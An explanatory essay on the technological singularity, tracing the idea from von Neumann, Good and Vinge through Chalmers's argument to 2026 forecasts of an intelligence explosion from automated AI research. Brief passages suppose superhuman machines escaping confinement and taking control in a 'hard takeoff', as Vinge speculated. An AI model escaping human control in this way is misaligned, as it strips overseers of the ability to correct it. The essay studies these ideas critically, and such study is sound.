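# The technological singularity: Vinge's argument, the case against it, and whether the change would stay digital

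## What the technological singularity means and where the idea came from

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives change so fast that earlier ways of predicting human affairs fail. In the usual account, people build machines more capable than themselves, those machines build better ones, and invention outruns human planning. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its best-known form in a short magazine piece in 1983 and a longer essay in 1993, though parts of it are older. Other writers have since attached the word to claims that Vinge did not make, so people who argue about "the singularity" may mean different things by it.

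### A word from mathematics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, most often because its value grows without limit near that point. An example is 1/(10 − t), where t is time in years. Its value is 1 at year nine, 10 about five weeks before year ten, and 100 less than four days before year ten. At year ten it has no value. After that it is negative, which is meaningless for a quantity such as computer speed, so a forecaster would have to stop using the formula at year ten.

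Steady exponential growth never produces a singularity in the strict sense. A quantity that doubles every year is 1,024 times larger after ten years and about a million times larger after twenty, but it has a finite value on every date. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) traces the technological use of the word to a function, the rate of progress, that has shot off toward infinity. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose books brought the word to a wide public, uses it as a metaphor. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) grants that growth rates will stay finite and will only look vertical to an unenhanced human being.

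Physicists also use the word "singularity" for the centre of a black hole, where the equations of general relativity give an infinite density. The event horizon surrounds the centre, and no light escapes from inside it, so an outside observer cannot see what happens there. Writers on technology have borrowed both ideas, the curve that shoots upward and the boundary that blocks the view, and have often treated them as the same idea.

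### From von Neumann to Vinge

Speculation about runaway progress is older than the electronic computer. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, point to the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 generalised the doubling rate of coal extraction into a "Law of Acceleration" for all technology. Adams later extended the law to thought and expected progress to resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest.

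The word "singularity" came into the subject through John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped design the first modern computers. After he died in 1957, his friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote a memorial article, *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), which recalled a conversation between them about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it was making in how people live. The trend appeared to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. Ulam was summarizing the conversation, so a reader cannot tell which man chose the word. He put quotation marks around the remark just before this one but not around this one, though Kurzweil and others print it as von Neumann's own statement. The summary does not mention intelligent machines.

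The statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities, in a passage that Vinge (1993) later quoted in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one in the twentieth century.

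That date was wrong, but his guess about the machine's design was more accurate. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) expected it to use vast artificial neural circuitry, and today's leading AI systems are very large artificial neural networks. He wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

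Good's argument combines a definition with a prediction. A machine that is better than every person at every intellectual task is, by definition, better than them at designing machines. How much better the next machine would be, and how long it would take to design, are factual questions that the definition doesn't settle. Each improvement could be smaller than the last, so that there would be no explosion, and Good's premises would still hold.

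Vinge applied the word "singularity" to the creation of machines more intelligent than people. He told the magazine *Locus* in 2001 that he had first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. In January 1983 he published a piece of about 900 words in *Omni*, a popular magazine of science and science fiction. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls it "My first in-print fling at the Singularity." The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes the key passage in its entry for *Singularity*. Vinge predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole".

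Vinge drew part of his evidence from science fiction. He thought its writers had already run into the problem, because nobody could extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future any more. To set a story more than a century ahead, he argued, an author needed a nuclear war in between to hold back progress so that the world would still be intelligible. Vinge said little about the engineering in 1983. Fisher and Severini note that he thought the process behind the transition could not yet be predicted and that this was not important. His 1993 essay gave a fuller argument, with dates.

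### Three claims under one name

By the 2000s, people used the word "singularity" for many different ideas. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, reviewed definitions and models ranging from conceptual sketches to detailed accounts of economic growth. Fisher and Severini, citing a later version of his survey, refer to at least nine overlapping theories. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) gave a shorter, more useful list of three claims: that technological change accelerates, that the future becomes unpredictable past some point, and that greater intelligence makes it possible to create still greater intelligence.

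Kurzweil is the main advocate of acceleration. Under what he calls the law of accelerating returns, each generation of technology supplies more powerful tools for making the next, so technology as a whole improves exponentially. He accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve, rising steeply and then levelling off, but argues that a new and steeper curve takes over as the old one flattens. He estimates that the rate of progress doubles every decade. If the first decade of this century is counted at twice the pace of the year 2000, and each later decade at twice the pace of the one before, the century contains 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years of progress at the 2000 pace, close to Kurzweil's own figure of roughly 20,000. He also uses such curves to predict dates. According to the forecasts collected in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an AI will be able to do everything a human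 can by 2029, and the singularity will follow by 2045, when people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines.

The claim about unpredictability rests on the idea that a person would have to be at least as clever as another mind to know what it will do, so it does not depend on a curve. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict its moves could play chess at its level. The strong form of the claim, that nothing about the world after smarter-than-human intelligence is predictable, goes further than this example can support, because a spectator who cannot predict any of Deep Blue's moves can still predict, with some confidence, that it will beat an amateur.

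The idea of feedback comes from Good. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence also raises the capacity to produce more of that technology. Yudkowsky compares the strong form of this feedback to a nuclear chain reaction. The process keeps growing until it reaches some physical limit if each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, and it dies out if the average is below one.

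Any of these claims can hold while the other two fail. Over a century, human engineers without intelligent machines to help them could double the speed of chips every two years, then every eighteen months, then every year. Change would be accelerating, but it would be predictable and no machine would be designing better machines. Alternatively, technology could advance at a steady pace while one laboratory built a single machine wiser than any person, which knew no more than its makers about how to build a better one. If governments followed its advice and nobody could guess what it would advise next year, the future would be unpredictable without any acceleration or feedback.

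Suppose that machines take over the design of machines, and that the first redesign adds 10 points on some measure of ability, the next adds 5, and the next 2.5. This is feedback, because each improved machine designs the next one. But if the gains keep halving, a forecaster can work out in advance that the total will never reach 20 points.

The modest forms of these claims support one another, but Yudkowsky objects to people mixing the strong forms. A forecaster who extends today's chip trends to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assumes that those new minds will do nothing unforeseeable and will not speed up the trend. The first assumption contradicts the strong unpredictability claim, and the second contradicts the strong feedback claim.

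Vinge wrote in 1993 that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and that without it rapid progress would bring only a "glut of technical riches", though elsewhere in the essay he also called the "intellectual runaway" the essence. He never counted acceleration alone as a singularity, whereas von Neumann's singularity, as Vinge understood it, came from technological progress in general. Vinge thought unpredictability would follow from the superhuman mind. In a 1995 *Wired* piece, which Elon University keeps in a collection of predictions, he explained that he used the word "singularity" because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". Of the three claims, his view is therefore closest to unpredictability, which is where Yudkowsky places him, with the condition that a greater intellect must be the cause.

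These differences affect how to read the announcements of 2026. In July Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, declared that the singularity had arrived (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*). In October Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic told economists and bankers at an International Monetary Fund meeting in Bangkok that it was evident the world was in the early stages of the singularity. As background, he described the year's spread of AI systems that work at the frontier of science, sometimes autonomously (Clark, 2026, *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*). *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) says Silicon Valley's leaders use the word to mean a turning point at which AI drives change faster than people can keep up with it.

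That last description is mostly about speed. A reader could accept it in full and still doubt that any existing machine meets Good's definition, or that the future has become unknowable in Vinge's sense. Other researchers have made a conditional claim about feedback. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close* that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, had joined scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic in warning that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion.

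### The terms of the argument

A superintelligence is an intellect far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. A chess program does not qualify because it excels at only one task. Good's "ultraintelligent machine" and Vinge's "superhuman intelligence" mean nearly the same thing as superintelligence.

Recursive self-improvement is the feedback loop in which AI helps make its successors. An AI system that writes part of the code for the next one is in such a loop, even if people direct the work and progress gets no faster as a result. An intelligence explosion is a large acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems building better AI systems. The machines that gained 10 points, then 5, then 2.5 were improving recursively, but there was no explosion because their progress was not accelerating.

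Compute is the computing hardware, and the time on it, that developers use to train, test and run AI systems. It is one of the things most likely to slow the loop down, because AI researchers, whether human or artificial, have to test their ideas on chips that somebody must first manufacture. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes three possible feedback loops, in which AI improves AI software, chip design or chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays, since each turn requires only training a new model, while the chip production loop has the longest, since it requires new factories.

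Diminishing returns set in when each further improvement takes more research effort than the last, as tends to happen once people have used up the easy ideas. An explosion is still possible, because better machines can also do more research. Suppose that a new generation of AI does research twice as fast as the one before. If the next improvement of the same size takes three times as much work, it will take one and a half times as long as the last one, and progress slows. If it takes only one and a half times as much work, it will take three quarters as long, and progress speeds up. Good did not make this comparison when he wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an explosion.

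An intelligence explosion would depend on whether the machines' ability grows faster than the difficulty of the research, and on how much a shortage of compute or some other slow step holds them back.

People also disagree about whether the effects would stay digital. Kurzweil expects that after the singularity no distinction will remain between physical and virtual reality. Others expect even very strong AI to transform software, media and other work done on screens but leave physical life much as it is. Knowing whether an intelligence explosion will happen wouldn't settle this disagreement. AI research could accelerate enormously inside data centres while people kept building houses, power lines and hospitals at the old pace. AI that improved steadily, without an explosion, could still change how people build them.

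## Vinge's 1993 argument, step by step

Vinge wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity* for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored in March 1993. The abstract predicted that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Vinge argued loosely, with many asides about science fiction, but his reasoning can be reduced to five premises.

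1. Technology can produce greater-than-human intelligence by at least four routes: artificial intelligence; large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users; interfaces so close that a person and a computer count as one superhuman mind; and biological improvement of the human brain.
2. Computer hardware has improved steadily for decades and will go on improving, which should bring at least one of these routes to its goal between 2005 and 2030.
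3. Once people can build a machine equal to a human mind, they will soon be able to build a better one.
4. Greater-than-human intelligence will make progress much faster, and that progress will include the creation of still more intelligent minds in still less time.
5. Every advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a law against superhuman machines would only ensure that somebody else built them first.

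If all five hold, superhuman intelligence is coming soon, nobody can stop it, and people's existing models of the world will fail when it arrives.

### What Vinge argued for and what he assumed

Vinge counted the number of routes as evidence in itself, since only one of them has to work. In the notes for a talk called "Species of Mind", Vinge (2010) still ranked this among the strongest arguments for a singularity. The argument is weaker than it looks, because the routes can fail together. Vinge wrote in his 1993 essay that the first three depend on better hardware, and in 2003 he added that the biological route does too, indirectly.

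If each route has a 30 per cent chance of success and the four are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 per cent. Now suppose that all four need hardware to keep improving, which has a 50 per cent chance of happening, and that each route then has an independent 60 per cent chance. Each still has a 30 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁴), or 49 per cent.

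Vinge had several decades of data on the hardware trend, along with an estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec of when computers would match the brain's raw power. Most of the dates in the essay rest on extending that trend. But Vinge also warned that the software would probably take "lots of false starts and experimentation", and that self-aware machines would therefore come only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. So the hardware trend gives some reason to expect no self-aware machines before a certain date, but much less reason to expect them by 2030, because nobody had a comparable trend for software.

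Vinge assumed that a human-level machine would lead to a better one. He wrote that there was "little doubt" about it but gave no argument. The hardware trend supplies part of the missing argument. If chips double in speed every two years, a program that thinks as well as a person today will think twice as fast in two years without any redesign. But a faster mind may not be a better one in the sense he needed, and he had doubts about that himself.

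Vinge argued briefly that a ban would fail because of competition. Fisher and Severini point out that this appeal to competition was new in 1993 and absent from his *Omni* piece ten years earlier. The argument explains why rivals would want to press on, but it doesn't show that they could never agree to stop. The only ban Vinge mentioned comes from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*. He also thought it impractical to confine a superhuman machine.

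Fisher and Severini class Vinge as a "strong transformationalist", someone who holds that technology will inevitably transform humanity. They contrast him with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who made that outcome conditional on current trends continuing and superintelligence being feasible. The label fits Vinge's tone better than his argument, because he wrote that the singularity will happen if it can happen, and then gave several reasons why it might be impossible.

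### The analogy with evolution

Vinge supported his claim of runaway progress with an analogy. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection allows, because it works only through what happens to real animals. As Vinge put it, "the world acts as its own simulator". If the climate turns cold, a species may grow thicker fur after many generations in which the thin-furred die young. A person can imagine the coming winter and sew a coat in the autumn. Vinge thought that running such "what if" trials in their heads let people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. He argued that machines running these trials much faster still would differ from people as radically as people differ from other animals.

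The comparison makes a large jump in the speed of invention believable, since one has happened before, but it gives less support to a series of jumps. Humans used their ability to simulate the world in their heads to build cities and computers, but not to design cleverer humans who could then design still cleverer ones. Vinge's only argument for the series was that there "seems no reason why" progress would not include the creation of still more intelligent minds on a shorter time scale. An obvious reason a doubter could give is diminishing returns.

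A mental trial is also limited by what the thinker already knows. The person who sews a coat knows what winter is like, but a machine working on a question nobody has answered may still have to wait for an experiment, however fast it thinks.

Vinge still considered the rise of humans the most recent precedent for the singularity, but by 2010 he saw a closer match in the Cambrian explosion, when a great variety of complex life forms appeared about half a billion years ago. That explosion took millions of years, but he expected as much variety and change within decades. The analogy suited his view that several routes might succeed at once and produce many kinds of mind.

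### Faster minds and different minds

Vinge distinguished two ways a mind could exceed ours. One, which he called weak superhumanity, is a human-like mind run faster. He imagined a mind that thinks a million times faster than a person and so would do a year of thinking in about 32 seconds. He guessed that it would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time, or tens of thousands of years at its own speed.

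Strong superhumanity is a different kind of mind, though Vinge admitted that he could not describe it precisely. He illustrated the difference by asking of a sped-up dog's mind, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" If the answer is no, speed alone cannot turn one kind of mind into another, though he allowed that cleverly rewiring the dog's mind first might give a different result.

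The distinction between weak and strong superhumanity creates a difficulty for Vinge's own argument. Faster chips would turn a human-level machine into a weakly superhuman one almost automatically. But Vinge thought that most speculation relied too much on weak superhumanity, and that the best guesses about life after the singularity came from thinking about the strong kind. Strong superhumanity would require a discovery about how to build minds, which the hardware trend doesn't guarantee. A supporter can reply that a human-level machine sped up a million times would have plenty of time to look for that discovery.

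In Vinge's description, strongly superhuman minds would exchange information at many different rates, some far faster than speech or writing. They could copy and merge parts of themselves, and grow or shrink to fit a problem. He thought this would undermine the idea of a separate, lasting self, and with it much of ordinary ethics, which assumes isolated minds that communicate slowly.

Vinge saw a problem even in a singularity that went perfectly. A person who lived for thousands of years with the same mental capacity would come to resemble "a repeating tape loop", so anyone who wanted to live indefinitely would have to keep growing, and might end up feeling little kinship with the person they had once been. He also listed worse outcomes, including physical extinction, though he wasn't sure that was the most frightening one.

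In the 1993 essay, Vinge describes a runaway that happens "perhaps in the blink of an eye". He added comments a decade later, and the essay was later anthologized with them as *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013). In the comments, he distinguished a hard takeoff, in which the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, from a soft takeoff, which takes decades or perhaps more than a century. People could plan for a soft takeoff, but a hard one would be like an avalanche. He thought the worst kind of hard takeoff would come at the end of an arms race between two states.

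Vinge's reasons for taking a hard takeoff seriously were again partly analogies. Gizmodo quotes a later essay in which he cited the rise of humans among the animals and the speed of malicious software such as the Slammer worm. A worm spreads by copying a finished program onto existing machines, so it shows how fast a new mind could spread once built, but it is poor evidence about how long the research would take.

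### Amplifying human intelligence

Two of Vinge's routes, computer networks and close human-computer interfaces, involve people as well as machines. He called this intelligence amplification, or IA, and wrote more about it than about AI. He counted every improvement in how people find and share information as a small step in IA, even if the engineers responsible have no such aim. He thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get a top score on any existing written intelligence test.

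He judged IA "very likely" to be a much easier route to superhuman intelligence than pure AI. He reasoned that evolution has already solved the hardest problems of building a mind, so it should be easier to extend human minds than to work out what people are and then build a machine to match. The argument assumes that builders need to understand a mind before they can make one. But evolution produced human minds without any understanding, and engineers now train neural networks whose inner workings they only partly understand.

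Many of Vinge's proposed projects were practical. He wanted programmers to design tools that combine human intuition with machine search, artists to work with computers as partners, decision-support systems to take guidance from their users as well as give it, and chess tournaments to admit teams of people and computers. His more speculative proposals involved direct connections to the nervous system. He thought a brain link that carried only 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients, and that a connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million. The optic nerve connection would require surgeons to place a huge web of electrodes with extreme precision, so he suggested experiments in which animal embryos developed with the connection in place.

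Vinge had hoped that IA would be safer, but he became unsure. One of his reviewers had objected that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". People have also evolved to be competitive over millions of years, and a machine built from scratch might lack that trait. In his notes, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) accepted the danger and suggested encouraging public research, because nobody can ban secret military research, and spreading the benefits to as many people as possible. He still saw an advantage in IA, because people whose abilities were rising would have a better chance of following events as the runaway approached.

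### How Vinge thought he could be wrong

Vinge allowed in 1993 that the singularity might never come ("Well, maybe it won't happen at all") and described what we would see in that case. His main worry was that the brain might be far more powerful than people supposed. He cited a workshop held in August 1992 by the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines. A minority there estimated that the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's power. Most agreed with Moravec that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that a single neuron does much more computing than the usual estimates allow, which could mean that 1992 machines were short of the brain's power by a factor of ten billion.

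These estimates imply very different dates. If hardware doubles every eighteen months, a factor of a thousand takes ten doublings, or fifteen years, and machines reach the brain's power in 2007. A factor of ten billion takes about 33 doublings, or fifty years, which puts the date at about 2042. So if the pessimists were right, Vinge's window would close before machines reached the brain's power, even if hardware kept doubling at the same rate.

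Vinge expected hardware progress to falter if machines could not become intelligent. Chip designs grow more complex with each generation, and he thought engineers would eventually need machines to do much of the design work. Without that help, engineers could not keep up, and hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s. The same would happen if the philosopher John Searle or the physicist Roger Penrose, who both argued against machine minds, was right. People would have very powerful computers, but none would ever develop a mind, and the period would look like both a golden age and an end of progress. The biologist Gunther Stent had predicted much the same in 1969, though he said the development of a transhuman intelligence would upset his forecast.

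By 2003 Vinge thought this passage had missed the strongest objection, that even with enough hardware, people might be unable to organise the parts into a mind. He half-jokingly proposed "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", that the greatest possible effectiveness of a software system grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of its hardware. If hardware effectiveness doubled every two years, this maximum would rise by the same fixed amount every two years. The exponential growth on which the whole argument depends would then produce only steady improvement. Vinge offered no evidence for the formula, but it shows how the hardware trend could continue without an intelligence explosion.

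He took this failure as the starting point for a talk in San Francisco. *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), the notes for that talk, describes an "Age of Failed Dreams". Large software projects fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Customers stop paying for faster chips that nobody can use, so manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law fails without any physical barrier. Research on new materials then stagnates, partly for lack of better computers. Data storage keeps improving the longest because its structure is simple and regular. People end up with superb entertainment and enormous databases, and in 2040 elderly nerds in retirement homes ask where the Singularity is.

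The rest of the talk sketched three long futures for such a world. In "A Return to MADness", environmental stress drives nations back to nuclear confrontation, which ends in a full nuclear exchange in a single afternoon. In "The Golden Age", population falls gently and education spreads. *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* (2007), a summary by the talk's hosts, the Long Now Foundation, says the population stabilises at around three billion. In "The Wheel of Time", civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers. Vinge found the Wheel much more plausible than the Golden Age and recommended self-sufficient settlements in space as insurance. He still considered the Singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome, as he had repeated at the start of the talk.

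### Vinge's predictions in December 2026

| What Vinge predicted or proposed in 1993 | Status |
|---|---|
| Superhuman intelligence within thirty years | Failed |
| Superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Undecided |
| Continued growth in hardware | Met |
| Automation of higher-level jobs | Met |
| "True" technological unemployment | Undecided |
| Human-computer teams in some chess tournaments | Met |
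| IA as an easier road than AI | Failed so far |
| The internet as a group mind that might get there first | Failed so far |
| Bans on superhuman machines are futile | Undecided |

The essay's thirty-year deadline passed in 2023 without a superhuman intelligence. A generous reader could say that the "means" to create one existed by then, but in the body of the essay Vinge predicts the creation itself. His wider window, which ends in 2030, has four years left. Vinge, who died in 2024, never changed it. He called it reasonable in 2003 and kept to it in 2010. Between those years, he said he would "personally be surprised if it hadn't happened by 2030", according to Boing Boing's *Vernor Vinge predicts singularity by 2030* (2009).

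Several forecasters now expect events that would fall inside Vinge's window. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows the work. They mean, roughly, AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers in the world if it could not have both. They moved their forecasts earlier after an outside estimate that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) collected similar revisions the same month and reported that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

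Vinge meant a mind that surpasses people "in every intellectual and creative dimension", so a machine that outdoes AI researchers would still fall short. His forecast would hold only if the remaining abilities followed within about three years. The economist John Quiggin doubts that they will. In October he joked in *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is twenty years away. Most of that post is a review he wrote in 2005, so it is weak evidence about the systems of 2026.

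Hardware kept improving after the early 2000s. The fastest supercomputer of mid-1993 performed about 60 billion calculations per second on the standard test, and in 2022 a machine passed a billion billion, roughly 17 million times as many. That increase far exceeds the factor of a thousand that the optimists at the 1992 workshop asked for, but it is about 600 times smaller than the pessimists' factor of ten billion, so their estimate of the brain remains untested. In *Is the singularity right around the corner?* (2019), SelfAwarePatterns expected chip progress to slow and perhaps stop between 2020 and 2025. But in late November 2026, Quiggin wrote in *The singularity and the knife-edge* that AI computation was becoming massively cheaper, though better software accounts for part of such savings.

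Quiggin's worry for the future resembles Vinge's Age of Failed Dreams, because in both, hardware builders stop when they run out of customers. Quiggin argued that if demand for computation grows too slowly as the price falls, investors will lose most of their money and the boom in data centres will halt. He thought it a bit more plausible that AI would transform coding and mathematics but leave many other fields largely unaffected. The software in his version works very well in a few places, unlike in Vinge's, which began with software that did not work.

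Programming is the clearest case of automation reaching higher-level jobs. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that coding agents, AI systems that write and test software on their own, had "exploded in usefulness and popularity". This also counts against the Age of Failed Dreams, since one of its symptoms was that writing software would remain a job for human engineers. Vinge advised people to watch for methods borrowed from biology, and the neural networks behind these agents are one example.

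"True" technological unemployment, in which displaced workers find no other work, is a stronger prediction. Even for programmers, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) placed in the future the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Vinge later described the earlier stage as a "Red Queen's race", in which people run faster and faster to stay where they are. In a talk quoted in *Vernor Vinge on Technological Unemployment* (Perry, 2013), he used his own trade as an example, that of a writer competing with e-books.

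The chess proposal was put into practice within a few years. In 2003 Vinge reported that Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, had developed matches between computer-assisted players, though as far as Vinge knew, ordinary tournaments still excluded such teams. He had also learned that Good proposed human-computer chess teams in 1965. Vinge wanted the teams to play better than a machine could alone. Programs have since become so much stronger than the best human players that a human partner can add little.

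What happened in chess could happen to intelligence amplification (IA) in general. A programmer who directs coding agents fits Vinge's description of IA well, and this mild form of it is now widespread. But the forecasts of 2026 concern the point when machines can do the work without the person. Direct links to the brain have not given anyone superhuman intelligence, so AI, which Vinge thought was the harder route, is ahead of IA.

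He was even more hopeful about the internet. The symposium version says that progress there "may run us into the Singularity before anything else". *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the version that *Whole Earth Review* printed that winter, omits the remark and says only that the internet was advancing fastest of the projects on his list. In 2007 Wikipedia offered some support for a modest version of the idea, since large numbers of strangers were producing something that none of them could have written alone. Nothing on the network has woken up, but the internet mattered in a way he had not described, because developers trained today's language models on the text that people had put there.

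The claim that nobody can stop the race is being seriously tested for the first time. Lifland and colleagues assumed no deliberate slowdown in their forecast, and Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has called for a pause until the security and alignment of AI systems are much better. Vinge would have expected any such pause to fail, because whoever ignored it would gain too much.

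## The case for an intelligence explosion

Good claimed that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow the first ultraintelligent machine, but he gave one sentence of argument for this, and Vinge gave almost none. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers turned their idea into an argument with numbered premises, so that an opponent would have to say which premise is false. Researchers at several leading AI companies and universities now defend a version that depends less on what intelligence is and more on how AI companies do research.

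### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers defined three levels of machine. An AI is at least as intelligent as an average person. An AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and an AI++ is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argued:

1. AI will exist before long, absent defeaters.
2. If AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
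4. So AI++ will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war would be one, and so would a decision not to continue. He kept the definition narrow because, if a defeater were anything that prevents a singularity, he would have shown only that a singularity will come unless something prevents it. Diminishing returns don't count, because a machine that cannot build a much better one lacks the relevant ability.

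In David Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. He put the chance of human-level AI by 2100 at more than half, but said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years. Unlike Vinge, he gave little weight to hardware trends, because he thought the main bottleneck was software and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

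Chalmers supported the first premise with arguments from the brain and from evolution. If the brain is a machine, people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. And since evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers with foresight should be able to produce it faster. Searle's objection that such a machine might have no real mind does not affect the argument, because Chalmers measures intelligence by what a system does.

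The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but parents can't refine the process to produce ever more intelligent children. Brain emulation has a similar limit, since a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is more promising, because engineers who reach human level by training a system can then improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Today's leading systems come from machine learning, so this premise looks stronger now than it did in 2010.

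Good's sentence belongs to the third premise, but his definition does not settle how much better each new machine will be than the last, or whether a machine that is more intelligent overall will also be a better designer.

Chalmers filled this gap with an explicit assumption, the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If people build a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves, it can design another 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and so on. At that rate, machines would pass a hundred times human intelligence, Chalmers's illustrative threshold, after 49 generations. He acknowledged that the gains might instead halve with each generation, and machines would then level off about 21 per cent above human intelligence.

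Chalmers's evidence for the thesis is thin. He compared Alan Turing, whose abilities led to the computer, with an average person, who designs nothing of importance. But many other people worked on early computers, and a computer is not a more intelligent version of Turing. The philosopher David Thorstad, whose objections appear in the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, argues that Chalmers conflates intelligence with design ability. Chalmers himself had suggested that denying the thesis might be the best way to oppose his argument. When he replied to 26 commentaries on his paper in 2012, he was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on the thesis.

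Chalmers also offered a version of the argument that doesn't depend on general intelligence. It requires only one ability that amplifies itself, so that a system with more of it can build systems with proportionately more still. Programming might be such an ability. The abilities people care more about, such as doing science or making weapons, would explode only if they rose along with programming. Chalmers suspected that enough of them would, but he called it an open question.

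### Generations that shorten

Chalmers distinguished growth in intelligence from growth in speed, which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had described in 1985. Suppose processors double in speed every two years and human-level AIs take over the design work. After two years the AIs run twice as fast, so their next two years of work take one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, and the next takes three. The total time, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, never exceeds four years.

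Chalmers then combined the two kinds of growth. Each machine in his example needs two years of its own time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. Within four calendar years there would be infinitely many generations, and both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level, which would be a singularity in the strict mathematical sense.

The series could not really continue forever, as Chalmers conceded. Relativity and quantum mechanics, or simply a finite supply of energy, would end it, and soon. After ten generations the machines would be 1,024 times as fast but only 2.6 times as intelligent. The designers of the forty-ninth generation, the first to pass a hundred times human intelligence, would have about a fifth of a microsecond for the whole job, during which light travels less than 70 metres.

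But Chalmers's argument does not depend on reaching infinity. Suppose that speed stops rising at 1,024 times the human level while intelligence continues to grow by 10 per cent a generation. Each further generation then takes about 17 hours, and the remaining 39 take about four weeks. Chalmers thought human minds were probably far from the physical limits, so even a series that ended at those limits could go far beyond human intelligence in a short time. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* reaches a related conclusion about recent models, that accelerating growth would probably end once the generation time, the length of one turn of the loop, could not get any shorter.

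The example also ignores the time it takes to manufacture faster processors. Designers who think a thousand times as fast do not make a factory run a thousand times as fast.

### Researchers that can be copied

In September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues argued in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that better software could be enough to cause one, even on existing chips. The paper has 22 authors, including Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) had made much the same case eighteen months earlier.

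Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Because they define it by pace, they don't need a scale on which one mind is 10 per cent more intelligent than another. In their version, the ability that amplifies itself is the ability to do AI research.

As AI systems get better and faster at research, a company using them has, in effect, a larger research workforce. That workforce builds better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again. Suppose a company's chips can run a million automated researchers, and these researchers find a way to run the same model with half the computation. The company can then run two million of them on the same chips. If they instead find a way to train a more capable model, their number may not grow, but each will get more done.

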